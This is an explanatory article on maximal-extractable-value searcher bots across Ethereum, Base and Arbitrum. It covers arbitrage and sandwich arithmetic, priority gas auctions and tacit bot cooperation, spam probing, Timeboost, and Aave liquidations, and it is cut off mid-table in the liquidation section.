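# Maximal-extractable-value searcher bots as a machine-to-machine market that no operator can halt

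## What are searcher bots, and how do they make money?

Searcher bots are programs that make money from the order in which transactions run on Ethereum and other blockchains. A bot scans pending trades and current prices, calculates whether its own transaction would be profitable at a particular point in the order, and bids for that position. The people and firms that run the bots are called searchers, and the profit they seek is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Searcher bots have traded with and against one another for years, and no operator has been able to pause them all. They are therefore a precedent, with an unusually complete public record, for economies in which automated agents deal with each other.

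### Transactions, blocks and fees

A blockchain is a public database shared by many computers. New entries arrive in batches called blocks, each of which contains a cryptographic reference to the one before it, so nobody can change an old block without changing every later one. On Ethereum, validators take turns adding blocks. Each validator has deposited at least 32 ETH (ether, the chain's own currency) as security. Time is divided into twelve-second slots, and for each slot the protocol pseudo-randomly picks one validator to propose the next block, according to *Block proposal* in Ethereum's documentation.

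The database holds programs as well as balances. A smart contract is a program that a developer uploads to the chain and anyone can run for a fee; *Technical intro to Ethereum* compares it to a vending machine. The exchanges and lenders described below are smart contracts. Their balances are public and their rules are fixed in code, so a bot can compute in advance how they will handle a given order.

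A transaction is a signed instruction from an account, for example to send ETH or call a smart contract. A program can hold the signing key, and the protocol cannot distinguish it from a human, although Ethereum's guide, *Transactions*, describes the account holder as a human. Once the sender broadcasts a transaction, it waits in the mempool, the public pool of transactions that are not yet in a block. Anyone, including a bot, can read the mempool.

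Every computation on Ethereum costs gas, a unit that measures the work involved. According to *Gas and fees*, the sender pays

fee = gas used × (base fee + priority fee)

The protocol sets the base fee and destroys it. The priority fee is a tip that the sender chooses and the block producer receives. Both are priced in gwei, each a billionth of an ETH. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, so with a base fee of 10 gwei per unit and a tip of 2 gwei per unit, it costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH.

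These two components pay for different things. *How Ethereum block building works today and why it matters* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) distinguishes a market for inclusion, where people pay to get their transactions into the block, from a market for position, where they pay to have them run before somebody else's. Position doesn't matter to someone sending dollars to a friend, but it can determine the outcome of a trade, because each transaction changes the balances before the next one runs.

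Bots also rely heavily on transactions being atomic, which means that either all the steps in a transaction take effect or none do. If one step fails, the chain undoes the rest, although the sender still pays for the gas. A programmer can therefore attach conditions to a trade, for example by having it cancel unless the bot finishes with more money than it started with. Atomicity also makes flash loans possible, in which a bot borrows a large sum, trades with it and repays it inside one transaction. If the repayment fails, the chain undoes the loan along with the trades.

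### Who gets the extractable value

*Maximal extractable value (MEV)* (also from Ethereum's documentation) defines the term as the most value that anyone can extract from producing a block, beyond the standard reward and gas fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions. The M originally stood for "miner". *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (Materwala, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the change: validators replaced miners when Ethereum switched its consensus system in September 2022, and the party extracting the value doesn't have to produce blocks.

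Validators leave it to searchers to find the opportunities, and searchers pay much of the proceeds to secure their place in a block. A rational searcher will pay anything up to the full profit, because keeping a little is better than getting nothing. In theory, validators could keep all of the profit themselves, since only the validator proposing a block can guarantee which transactions it contains and in what order. Specialist firms called builders and intermediaries called relays now operate between searchers and validators.

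### One arbitrage, worked through

The simplest opportunity is a price difference between two exchanges. Most exchanges on Ethereum are automated market makers, in which a smart contract holds a pool of two tokens and calculates a price from their balances rather than from a list of buy and sell orders. In the basic design, which Uniswap describes in its developer documentation, the balances x and y satisfy x × y = k, where k stays constant through every trade (fees aside). A trader who takes out one token must put in enough of the other to preserve the product, so each further unit costs more than the last.

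Suppose pool A holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token meant to be worth one US dollar. Pool B holds 1,000 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC. ETH costs 2,000 USDC in A and 2,100 in B, and neither pool charges a fee. A bot buys q ETH from A and sells them to B:

cost in A = 2,000,000 × q / (1,000 − q)

proceeds from B = 2,100,000 × q / (1,000 + q)

Buying ETH raises its price in A, and selling it lowers the price in B. The bot should keep trading until the two prices meet, since any more ETH would cost more than it sells for. If q is the amount of ETH traded, the prices meet when (1,000 + q) / (1,000 − q) equals the square root of 1.05, which gives q ≈ 12.2 ETH. The purchase costs about 24,695 USDC, the sale returns about 25,305, and the bot keeps about 610.

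| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| ETH before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| USDC before | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 |
| ETH after | 987.8 | 1,012.2 |
| USDC after | 2,024,695 | 2,074,695 |
| Price of ETH after | about 2,050 | about 2,050 |

The bot buys and sells in one atomic transaction, so it never risks holding ETH that it cannot sell. With a flash loan, it needs very little money of its own.

Suppose a second bot has found the same opportunity and its identical transaction runs immediately after the first. The prices are already equal, so buying 12.2 ETH from A now costs about 25,312 USDC and selling them to B returns about 24,702, a loss of 610. A well-written bot cancels the trade and loses only its gas fee. The bot whose transaction ran first earns the whole 610 USDC, no matter how many others spotted the gap or how narrowly it beat them. Each bot should therefore be willing to bid nearly 610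 USDC for first place. The next section covers how they bid without an auctioneer.

Real pools charge fees, which reduce both the size of the best trade and its profit. According to *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a trader who puts q units into a pool with balances x and y and a fee rate f receives y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q). With a fee of 0.3 percent in each pool, the best trade in the example falls to about 10.7 ETH and the profit to about 470 USDC. If the price gap is small enough, no trade is profitable and the gap stays open.

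### The main strategies

Trades like the one above are atomic arbitrage, in which everything happens on one chain, inside one transaction. Opportunities often appear when a user's large swap in one pool pushes its price away from the price in other pools. These opportunities are irregular and sometimes very large.

Arbitrage between the chain and centralised exchanges such as Binance, which traders call CEX-DEX or statistical arbitrage, is a steadier business. Prices on a centralised exchange move continuously, while a pool on Ethereum can update only once every twelve seconds, so the two prices diverge whenever the market moves. A bot buys the token that is cheaper on the chain and, once the block confirms the purchase, sells it on the exchange. It makes the on-chain trade first because that trade is the uncertain one, as a rival may get there earlier. Since no atomic transaction can span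 both venues, the searcher needs capital and risks the price moving against it between the two trades.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified 7.2 million such trades by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimated the extracted value at $233.8 million, about 0.1% of the $241.7 billion traded. For the three largest searchers, the median profit per trade was between $0.86 and $1.65 after payments to builders. The blockchain shows only half of each trade, so the researchers inferred the other half. They assumed that each searcher sells when its typical margin peaks, usually a second or so after the start of the slot, and they regard the results as an upper bound.

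Liquidation is the third strategy. Lending contracts require borrowers to post collateral. When its value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, so bots compete to do this first.

Sandwiching is the strategy that most clearly harms another user. A bot finds a pending purchase in the mempool, buys the same token just before it and sells just after. Suppose a user sends 20,000 USDC to pool A to buy ETH. Without interference, the user would receive 9.90 ETH, and the order allows for up to 1 percent less. A bot that first spends about 10,126 USDC in the pool raises the price just enough that the user receives the minimum, 9.80 ETH. The bot then sells its ETH for about 10,328 USDC and keeps 202 USDC, roughly what the user lost. Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* traces a real case in which the victim's order had been in the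 mempool for ten seconds.

Materwala and colleagues divide MEV into value-creating and value-diverting types. Arbitrage brings prices into line, and liquidation protects lenders. Sandwiching only moves money from a user to a searcher. The distinction is useful, although a single bot can do both, and all bots bid for position in the same blocks.

### Who pays for priority on Ethereum

Searchers hide their methods, but their payments for position in a block are public. The most recent survey is *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, by Rosenmayr and Samadi (August 2026). Both work at Greenfield, an investment firm with stakes in CoW Protocol, NuConstruct and the parent company of Titan, a leading block builder. Their data come from the blockchain and anyone can rerun the queries, which limits how far those stakes could bias the figures.

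They find that MEV accounts for roughly 66 to 80 percent of all priority fees in a given week. In a 45-day sample of the hundred largest payers from May 2026, the share was 69 percent. In early 2024, the biggest spenders were trading bots on the messaging service Telegram. Retail speculators used them to buy newly launched tokens before others did. These bots have since declined, apart from a recent revival led by one called GMGN. Most of the remaining fees come from swaps inside wallets such as MetaMask and from millions of ordinary token transfers that each overpay very slightly. Total spending on priority fees has fallen considerably since early 2024.

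Within MEV, arbitrage against centralised exchanges is the largest category, with 70 to 85 percent of the trading volume and often half of the fees. Atomic arbitrage has recently contributed more than a quarter of the fees. Sandwiching paid more than 60 percent of the fees in early 2024, but its share then fell as users moved their trades out of the public mempool, which 92 percent of volume on decentralised exchanges now bypasses. That share has since rebounded sharply, though Rosenmayr and Samadi put it at 35 to 51 percent in one passage and 45 to 60 percent in another. They guess that two sandwich operators are in a bidding war, which would raise fees without adding victims.

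Bots using these three strategies to correct prices or exploit other people's orders account for about 49 percent of trading volume on Uniswap, one of the main exchanges.

Estimates of how much revenue searchers keep as profit differ widely. According to Ethereum's documentation, they give up 90 percent or more of their revenue on the most contested trades, and earlier Greenfield work also assumed an average margin of about 10 percent for arbitrage against exchanges. Wu and colleagues found higher median margins, at 18 to 28 percent for the three leaders and above 50 percent for several smaller searchers. Their figures are upper bounds, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

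Searchers also operate on Base, a layer-2 chain (one that runs on top of Ethereum). Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) tracked 3,032 searcher addresses there in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*. Trades on decentralised exchanges were a fifth of Base's transactions in 2025 but paid 58 to 70 percent of priority fees.

### Who runs the bots, and what they are

There are far fewer serious operators than addresses. In arbitrage against exchanges, the trading firm Wintermute and an unidentified newcomer known by the start of its address, 0xbdb3, together pay 83 percent of the priority fees. The newcomer packs fifty or more swaps into a single transaction. In sandwiching, a pseudonymous operator called jaredfromsubway has for years paid most of the fees, usually 70 to 85 percent, though these figures predate the theft of more than 15 million dollars from its main contract.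 Only atomic arbitrage has no dominant player. Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute this partly to flash loans, which remove the advantage of having capital.

*The Bidding Games* (Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare insider's description of a professional bot. Several of the researchers work at MEV-X, a company in Moscow. The paper studies Polygon, a separate chain with sealed-bid auctions that last about a quarter of a second. Five to eight searchers were usually active each week, and only 17 in total over nine months.

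The bot they describe is a chain of fast services, written in languages such as Rust or C++, that runs beside its own copy of the blockchain. A rough filter first discards mempool transactions that offer no chance of profit. The bot simulates the rest to see how each would change the pools' balances, then lists the circular routes through the affected pools, such as from USDC to ETH and back. It drops any route whose prices multiply to one or less, because trading around it cannot make a profit. For each remaining route, a numerical optimiser finds the best trade size, as in the worked example. The bot then submits its bid, which is the expected profit multiplied by a constant fraction set by the programmer.

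The bots are fixed rules and optimisers. They use no language model, mostly because a large model cannot reason to an answer within a quarter of a second.

There are small signs that bidding is changing. Seoev and colleagues replaced the constant bid with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. In replays of past Polygon auctions, a version that used recent results captured 49 percent of the profit available to a bidder with perfect knowledge of its rivals. A version without that history won more auctions but made less money because it overpaid.

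In 2026, Wen and colleagues used language models to write searcher bots. In their system, EVAGE, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 draft the code, test it against a copy of the chain and fix what fails. The finished bot is ordinary deterministic software. For less than 60 dollars in model costs, the agents adapted 11 strategies to two other types of exchange and moved some of them to other chains. They also produced five new variants, mostly by choosing trade sizes better. In one historical case this raised the profit from 9.8 to 71.3 ETH. The tests assumed unlimited capital and no competitors, so the profits are a poor guide to what such a bot would earn against Wintermute. The low model costs are more informative, because they show that writing and porting these programs, which has been slow expert work, is getting easier.

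Cheaper bots may also be easier to exploit. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) models AI agents that trade across several chains using rules that depend almost entirely on public data. Anyone who works out an agent's rule can predict its trades and position a bot ahead of them. To protect itself, the agent has to randomise its behaviour, which reduces its profit. This result is so far theoretical.

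## How do bots compete when nobody runs the auction?

In Ethereum's early years, bots competed for first place in a block by publicly outbidding each other. Nobody designed these contests. They arose because block producers sorted transactions by fee, and the network let a sender replace a pending transaction with a copy that paid more. When two bots found the same opportunity, each kept raising its fee, several times a second, until the next block arrived. On newer and cheaper chains, bots instead flood the chain with speculative attempts or pay for a head start.

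*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), the founding study of the field, named the bots' bidding contests "priority gas auctions" and introduced the term "miner extractable value."

### Recording the bids

At the time, miners produced Ethereum's blocks and kept the whole fee. Each transaction offered a single gas price, with no separate base fee. It also carried a serial number called a nonce, and the chain accepted only one transaction per nonce from each account. To raise its bid, a bot resent its transaction with the same nonce and a higher gas price. Miners kept the better-paying version and dropped the other.

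The blockchain shows only the bids that reached a block. To capture the rest, Daian and colleagues modified the standard Ethereum software to log pending transactions and ran it on six machines around the world. In nine months they collected about 708 million observations of suspected arbitrage bots. The number of bids was much smaller, because the machines usually received each bid hundreds of times from different neighbours.

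The study focuses on what it calls pure revenue trades, in which a bot makes several trades in one atomic transaction and gains in every token involved. These are easy to recognise and value. They had earned bots more than 6 million dollars, which is a lower bound because the researchers covered only some exchanges.

The researchers also influenced the market they were measuring. In August 2017 some of them published a blog post about arbitrage on the exchange Etherdelta, with results from their own bot, which won 58 percent of the opportunities it tried for. Most of the profitable bots in the later data appeared soon after that post and quickly outcompeted the researchers' bot. Members of the team also released GasToken, which bots soon needed to stay competitive because it let them store gas when it was cheap and use it when it was expensive.

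### One auction, bid by bid

On 15 November 2018, a user of the exchange TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error. Two bots tried to gain about 0.79 ETH by buying the token from another user and selling it to this buyer in a single transaction. The table omits 75 of their bids and lists the rest in gwei per unit of gas, in the order the monitoring machines received them.

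| Seconds elapsed | Bot 0x6BEc | Bot 0xb8D7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (won) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (lost, but paid) |
| 13.383 | 5,834.77 | |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | | 7,701.08 |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

Bot 0x6BEc sent 42 bids in 13.4 seconds, and 0xb8D7 sent 43 in 12.1 seconds. The winning bid went out after 4.9 seconds. The winning transaction used 113,265 units of gas at 134.02 gwei, so the winner paid about 0.015 ETH, or 2 percent of what it gained. The miner also included the rival's failed transaction, which used 33,547 units of gas before it stopped and cost the rival 0.0045 ETH.

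The mining pool settled the contents of its block at about the fifth second, but the bots could not detect this until the finished block reached them. They therefore kept bidding for almost nine seconds after their bids could no longer affect the block.

The prices also show what rules the bots were following. Starting at 25 gwei and raising the price by 15 percent 42 times gives 8,856.24 gwei, exactly the last bid of 0xb8D7. After its opening bid, every listed bid by 0x6BEc is about 0.2 percent above a price in this sequence. The winning bid beat a bid by 0xb8D7 that the monitoring machines received 0.65 seconds later. Bids may have arrived out of order, but the programmer of 0x6BEc seems to have worked out the rival's rule and was bidding against its next move.

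By the last bids, winning at a loss was cheaper than giving up, because a losing bot also pays. At 8,856 gwei, a transaction that used as much gas as the winner's would have cost 1.00 ETH and earned 0.79, a loss of 0.21. If 0xb8D7 had stopped at 7,701 gwei and lost, its failed attempt would have cost about 0.26 ETH. Economists call this a dollar auction, in which the loser pays as well as the winner and two people can end up bidding more than a dollar for a dollar.

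### Why bots bid more than once

Daian and colleagues model the contest as a game between two bots for a prize worth 1. Four features of the network determine how it goes:

- **The end is random.** Miners found a block every 15 seconds on average, and the time already spent waiting made no difference to when the next would come. The probability that the auction is over by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), with λ equal to 1/15 per second.
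- **Each bot sees the other's bids late.** The delay depends on how well the bot is connected.
- **The loser pays part of its last bid.** This covers the gas that its failed transaction used.
- **Raises have a minimum size and spacing.** Parity, then the most common Ethereum software, required each new bid to exceed the same bot's previous one by 12.5 percent. No such rule applied between rivals, so a bot could beat the other's bid by a tiny margin.

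The bots bid repeatedly because the auction ends at a random moment. If they could predict exactly when it would close, each would wait and send one bid at the last instant, too late for the other to respond. That amounts to a sealed-bid auction. When both bots can calculate the prize, each has to bid just below the prize's full value, and the miner gets almost everything. The paper predicted that sealed bids would become normal under proof of stake, where blocks arrive on a regular schedule. Ethereum's bots did later move to sealed bids, through private channels.

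Bots in the data competed mainly in two ways. In blind raising, a bot starts at a bid b and raises it by a fixed percentage f at fixed intervals, regardless of what its rival does. Its k-th raise brings the bid to b × (1 + f)^k. Common values of f were 12.5, 21 and 70 percent. In reactive counterbidding, a bot waits until a rival overtakes it, then immediately retakes the lead by the smallest amount allowed. It gives up only when winning would cost more than losing.

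A well-connected counterbidder does well against a blind raiser, which raises its bid without reacting to its rival, because the raiser leads only until the counterbidder responds. If the response takes 0.1 seconds, the probability that a block arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−0.1/15), or about 0.7 percent. But if the counterbidder's delay is longer than the gap between the raiser's bids, the raiser has the advantage. It has already sent its next bid by the time the counterbidder receives the last one, so the counterbidder is always responding to an outdated price. The bots' response times fell steadily over the period of the study.

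### Cooperation without an agreement

Every raise transfers some of the prize to the miner, whichever bot wins, so both bots would earn more if they raised slowly. They could take turns, each waiting a set time and then raising by the minimum. Whichever bot was ahead when the block arrived would get the prize, so each would win about half the time, at a low price.

A bot could cheat by bidding early or by bidding far above its rival. In the cooperative strategy that Daian and colleagues analyse, the rival punishes this at once with a bid so high that neither can profit. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

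A cheating bot can then gain only if the block arrives before the punishment does. The researchers used their measurements to set a turn at 0.4 seconds and the delay at 0.1 seconds. Cheating gives a bot a 0.1-second lead, which carries a 0.7 percent chance of winning, but rules out any later profit. Waiting for the next turn gives it a 0.4-second lead, which carries a 2.6 percent chance, with more turns to follow. The researchers compared the two choices at every turn until the minimum raises would have used up the whole prize, which takes 17 rounds, and cooperation was always more profitable. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither bot can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

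The arrangement depends on fast detection. In another case the paper plots, turns last two seconds but detection takes three, so a cheating bot leads for longer than an honest turn would allow. Once cheating is profitable on one turn, it is also profitable on the turn before, because the bot has no cooperation left to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

The operators don't need to contact each other to do this. The bids are public, so each operator can see whether a rival is sticking to the pattern. Programmers could arrive at the strategy by trial and error, keeping whatever settings made money.

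The size of the raises is the best evidence that something like this happened. Early in the data, bots raised their bids by widely varying amounts, but later almost all raised by either 12.5 percent, the minimum, or 15 percent. The winners of contested auctions also kept most of the revenue on average, although a noticeable group made roughly nothing. The paper's best-known figure is that the median bot kept 65 percent of the revenue after paying its fee, across 138,948 pure revenue trades. This is less informative because most of those trades had only one bidder, and the calculation leaves out the cost of servers and failed attempts.

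Daian and colleagues claim only that the bots moved towards more cooperative behaviour, not that they cooperated perfectly or played the model's exact equilibrium. Even this is hard to establish from the size of raises, since a purely selfish bot also prefers the smallest raise that puts it ahead. Timing would be a better test, because cooperation requires bots to hold back bids that they could already send. The researchers describe slow, alternating bids as a common pattern, but they also found that bots were responding faster and raising more often per auction, as they would in an arms race. The model shows that bots could cooperate without an agreement, and the data are consistent with this but do not rule out ordinary competition.

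Operators could also have agreed privately to divide the opportunities between them, leaving a single bidder on each. The researchers found many trades with only one bidder but could not tell whether this was due to a secret agreement or a lack of rivals.

### What the bidding cost other people

In the auction for Free Coin, bots sent 85 competing messages over one trade worth 0.79 ETH. *MEV Ecosystem Evolution from Ethereum 1.0* (Rasheed, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports that such bidding congested the network and swelled the mempool. Miners also favoured the transactions with the highest fees, so ordinary users who had offered less waited longer.

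Failed transactions take up space as well. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection*, estimate that a failed trade on an automated market maker typically uses 10 to 20 percent of the gas of a successful one. In their model, each bot either makes a single bid or stays out, and losers pay a fraction of what they would have paid for success. The probability that a bot stays out is

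p = (r × g / (V − g + r × g))^(1/(N − 1))

where V is the value of the opportunity, g the base fee for a successful transaction, r the fraction of it that a loser pays, and N the number of bots. Take five bots, an opportunity worth 10 dollars, a base fee of 1 dollar and a loser's share of 20 percent. Each bot then stays out 38 percent of the time. On average about three take part, so the block carries two failed transactions for each successful one.

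The bots' expected profit in this model is zero. Daian and colleagues found healthy profits, but under different rules. Here the bots bid once without seeing each other's bids, so they can't take turns.

A block producer can avoid the waste by offering revert protection, which means leaving failed transactions out of the block and charging nothing for them. Zhu and colleagues show that this should raise the producer's revenue even though it gives up the losers' fees. When failure costs money, all the bots sometimes stay out at once (slightly less than 1 percent of the time in the example), and nobody pays for the opportunity. Two of the team worked at Uniswap Labs, whose chain, Unichain, was due to offer revert protection.

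### A reason to rewrite the chain

Daian and colleagues were most worried about the blockchain's security, which depends on miners earning more from extending the chain than from attacking it. The usual reward was 3 ETH per block, but in one block in their data, a single arbitrage earned 101.6 ETH because of an error in an exchange's pricing formula. A miner who saw that block could try to replace it with another version and take the money.

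The paper describes two such attacks. In one, called undercutting, a miner produces a rival version of a recent, valuable block and leaves some fees unclaimed to give other miners a reason to build on the rival block. Earlier researchers had expected this to endanger Bitcoin only around 2140, when its block rewards run out. On Ethereum, extractable value could provide the motive much sooner.

The second attack, which the paper calls a time-bandit attack, rewrites older blocks. Suppose a token rose from 1 dollar to 3 dollars within a day, after a million dollars' worth had traded at the old price. An attacker who controls most of the network's computing power could rewrite the day's blocks to become the buyer in all of those trades and gain 2 million dollars. By one estimate from March 2019, renting enough power for 24 hours would have cost about 1.78 million dollars, leaving a profit of roughly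 220,000 dollars.

The researchers calculated the incentive for an attack but did not observe one. Their calculation assumes that someone could rent most of Ethereum's mining power for a day. Ethereum no longer has miners, so those costs don't apply now, but Daian and colleagues expected the incentive to persist in any proof-of-stake system where a new block can displace a recent one.

### Blind probing on fast, cheap chains

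Competition works differently on Base, a layer-2 chain where a single operator, called the sequencer, orders transactions. Bots can see little of what is pending, blocks arrive every two seconds, and a failed attempt costs very little. A bot can send a constant stream of transactions instead of first finding an opportunity and then bidding for it. Each transaction checks current prices when it runs and trades only if it finds a profit.

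Suppose a user's trade opens a price gap, and S of these probes land in the same block in random order. The probability that at least one comes after the trade is S/(S + 1), which is 50 percent for one probe and 90 percent for nine. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) builds on this formula and assumes that bots add probes until another would not be profitable. If probes are cheap, bots add a great many. Ordering transactions by priority fee reduces the spam, but only if enough of the scarce space is in the early, valuable part of the block.

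Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, collected 21.4 million arbitrages on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, together with 986 million failed attempts by the same 4,365 bots. To classify how the bots searched, they sampled up to 50 successful trades per bot per week and compared the pools each transaction inspected with the pools where it traded. They classed bots as searching blindly if they inspected more pools than they used, and as targeted if they chose their route before sending the transaction. A middle group checked prices on the chain, but only along the route where it then traded.

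| Type of bot | Arbitrages (millions) | Failed attempts (millions) | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 7.67 | 23.63 | 42.5% | 0.000095 ETH |
| Checks one route | 8.83 | 27.63 | 18.5% | 0.000045 ETH |
| Blind | 4.87 | 934.30 | 4.6% | 0.000253 ETH |

Blind bots made 23 percent of the arbitrages but 95 percent of the failed attempts, or about 190 failures for each success. They used 20 percent of all the gas on Base, while the successful arbitrages of all three groups together used 1.3 percent. Failed transactions rarely show how a bot searches, so Wu and Öz assumed that each bot's failures in a given week used the same method as its successes. The gap between the groups is far too wide for a few wrong labels to explain.

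Two of Base's rule changes during this period show how bots respond when an operator alters the terms of competition.

Flashblocks took effect on 7 July 2025. It divides each two-second block into 200-millisecond slices, and the earliest slices have the least room. A transaction that inspects dozens of pools uses a lot of gas and may not fit into the first slice, so one that uses less gas can execute before it. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with four weeks after it. The number of blind bots fell from 782 to 157. The bots that disappeared had searched the most heavily, while those that stayed cut their typical number of price checks per trade from 39 to 12. The average success rate of targeted bots rose from 36 to 44 percent.

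Yet the blind bots' failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 to 70.5 million, because the bots that stayed or arrived sent more than four times as many each. Flashblocks had made heavy transactions less competitive without making frequent ones more expensive. Before July, the blind bots' spam had used between a third and nearly half of Base's gas. Its share later fell to about 15 percent, when a few extremely active bots left or cut back.

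Flashblocks probably wasn't the only reason blind bots left, since they were already leaving in June as a boom in AI-themed tokens faded. But a comparison of the two weeks before Flashblocks with the two weeks after shows the same pattern, with the number of blind bots falling from 387 to 112 while arbitrage activity rose slightly.

The other change was a minimum base fee, which Base introduced on 4 December 2025 at 200,000 wei per unit of gas and raised in steps to 5 million wei by 19 February 2026. Even at that final level, the minimum cost of a typical failed probe of 277,000 gas is tiny, at 0.0000014 ETH. But a blind bot pays this some 190 times per success, or about 0.00027 ETH, which is slightly more than its average cost per success over the whole period. A targeted bot fails only about three times per success, so the fee adds little to its costs.

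Blind bots fell from 22 to 8.4 percent of active bots as the minimum rose. Those that left mostly needed many attempts to win small trades. Bots that probed just as often for larger trades could afford to stay. Wu and Öz treat this result with caution, because trading was quiet in December and a burst of new opportunities came in January.

Blind probing can also return quickly. In early September 2025, two newly launched tokens, AVNT and MIRROR, attracted a rush of bots. Of the 504 blind bots active that month, 464 appeared only in those few weeks. Blind bots sent 147 million failed transactions in that time, mostly from these short-lived entrants. Once the trading routes were familiar, targeted bots took over much of the business.

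The operator has mixed incentives because bots pay fees even on failed attempts. These attempts accounted for more than 60 percent of the priority fees that Base collected from arbitrage bots before Flashblocks, and about 40 to 45 percent afterwards.

### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

Arbitrum, another layer-2 chain, originally ran transactions in the order they reached its sequencer. This was meant to reward speed, but transactions travel across the public internet with unpredictable delays. A bot could improve its chances by sending many copies of a transaction, since only one had to arrive first.

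Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this as a lottery in which each copy is a ticket. If N bots compete for an opportunity worth V and each failed copy costs C, then in equilibrium they send

total copies = (N − 1)/N × V/C

If five bots compete for a prize of 10 dollars and each copy of a transaction costs 5 cents, they send 160 copies between them and spend 8 dollars in total. Only one copy succeeds. Cheaper transactions make this worse, because bots send more copies as the cost of each one falls.

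Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum has instead sold a head start in an auction called Timeboost. Bots submit sealed bids for the next one-minute round, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, the sequencer handles the winner's transactions immediately and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The proceeds go to the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the chain. In the model, the auction cuts the total number of copies because the losers have less reason to compete, and the money that bots used to waste on failed copies goes into their bids.

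Early results support the theory. Capponi and Zhu counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other in the two months before and after the launch, with four other chains as a comparison. Repeated transactions fell on Arbitrum relative to the other chains, and revenue from failed copies and the auction rose. Their estimates from Arbitrum alone suggest repeats dropped by about 36 to 44 percent. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one treated chain over a short period.

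Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed Timeboost until April 2026 and judged it much less favourably. They found that about 30 percent of fast-lane transactions failed, and argue that the auction moved spam into the lane instead of eliminating it. But they also found that the failure rate across the whole chain fell from 13.8 to 12.6 percent. They measure all failures, without a comparison group, whereas Capponi and Zhu measure repeated copies. Together, the studies suggest that Timeboost reduced duplication somewhat but left many failed transactions.

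Its greater weakness is a lack of bidders. Three participants won 99.74 percent of the rounds. Two are trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, which use the lane mainly for arbitrage against centralised exchanges. The third is Kairos, a service that buys the lane for a minute and resells access one transaction at a time.

For most of Timeboost's first year, Wintermute and Selini bid against each other. On 12 February 2026 they either stopped bidding or cut their bids sharply, and began getting access through Kairos. Kairos then won almost every round at close to the reserve price, the lowest bid Arbitrum would accept. Arbitrum raised the reserve on 18 February, and for a while nobody bid. It lowered the reserve on 25 February, and Kairos then won about 78 percent of the rounds.

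Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, found that winners paid 62.7 percent of their own bid in early February and 14.8 percent after the change. Mamageishvili works at Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum, so the finding reflects poorly on his own employer's design.

The paper considers three explanations. Reselling the lane in smaller pieces might bring in new searchers and increase the total profit. Buying access at the last moment might also increase the profit by helping bots choose better trades. Or the two main rivals might have stopped competing, in which case the same firms would earn about the same from arbitrage while Arbitrum received less. The data fit the third explanation best.

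This resembles the cooperation that Daian and colleagues described, with a shared supplier in place of alternating bids. Mamageishvili and colleagues stress that they saw no explicit agreement, and there is an innocent explanation. According to Messias and Torres, Kairos introduced a dedicated service for arbitrage against exchanges, which let the firms pay for the transactions they sent instead of for a whole minute. In an average round, the winner had used the lane in only about 11 percent of the blocks. Each firm could have switched for that reason alone, and the price would still have collapsed because there were only two of them. The firms pay for this service outside the blockchain, so the public record does not show how much of Arbitrum's lost revenue went to them and how much to Kairos.

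## How do liquidation bots work, and when do they deepen a crash?

Liquidation bots compete for position in a block just as arbitrage bots do, but lenders depend on them. Lending contracts don't identify their borrowers, so lenders can't take them to court. When collateral loses value, the contract relies on outside bots to repay the loan and take the collateral while it still covers the debt. The bots usually sell that collateral at once in a market that is already falling, which can make a crash worse.

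Most of the evidence comes from Aave, the largest lending system of this kind. Its contracts held about 34 billion dollars in July 2025, according to *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Chiu and Danisman, 2026). Holders of the AAVE token set its rules through an organisation called the Aave DAO, which hires outside firms to manage risk.

### When a loan becomes liquidatable

Lenders deposit tokens in shared pools, and borrowers draw on those pools after posting collateral worth more than the loan. Aave measures the safety of each loan by its health factor:

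health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

Aave's governance sets the threshold for each token as a fraction, which is lower for more volatile tokens. Once the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the position.

Suppose a borrower owes 15,000 dollars against 10 ETH, with a liquidation threshold of 0.83 and a liquidation bonus of 5 percent. The health factor falls to 1 when the price of ETH falls to 15,000 / (10 × 0.83), or about 1,807 dollars. At 1,800 dollars it is 0.996, and a bot may repay up to half the debt. The bot repays 7,500 dollars and receives collateral worth that amount plus the bonus, which is 7,875 dollars, or 4.375 ETH. It gains 375 dollars.

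The borrower now owes 7,500 dollars against 5.625 ETH. The health factor is back up to 1.12, and ETH would have to fall to about 1,606 dollars before a bot could liquidate again.

If the price falls too quickly for the bots to keep up, the outcome is worse. Aave lets them repay the whole debt at once when the health factor is below 0.95. The price ranges for the original loan are as follows.

| Price of ETH (dollars) | Health factor | What a bot can do |
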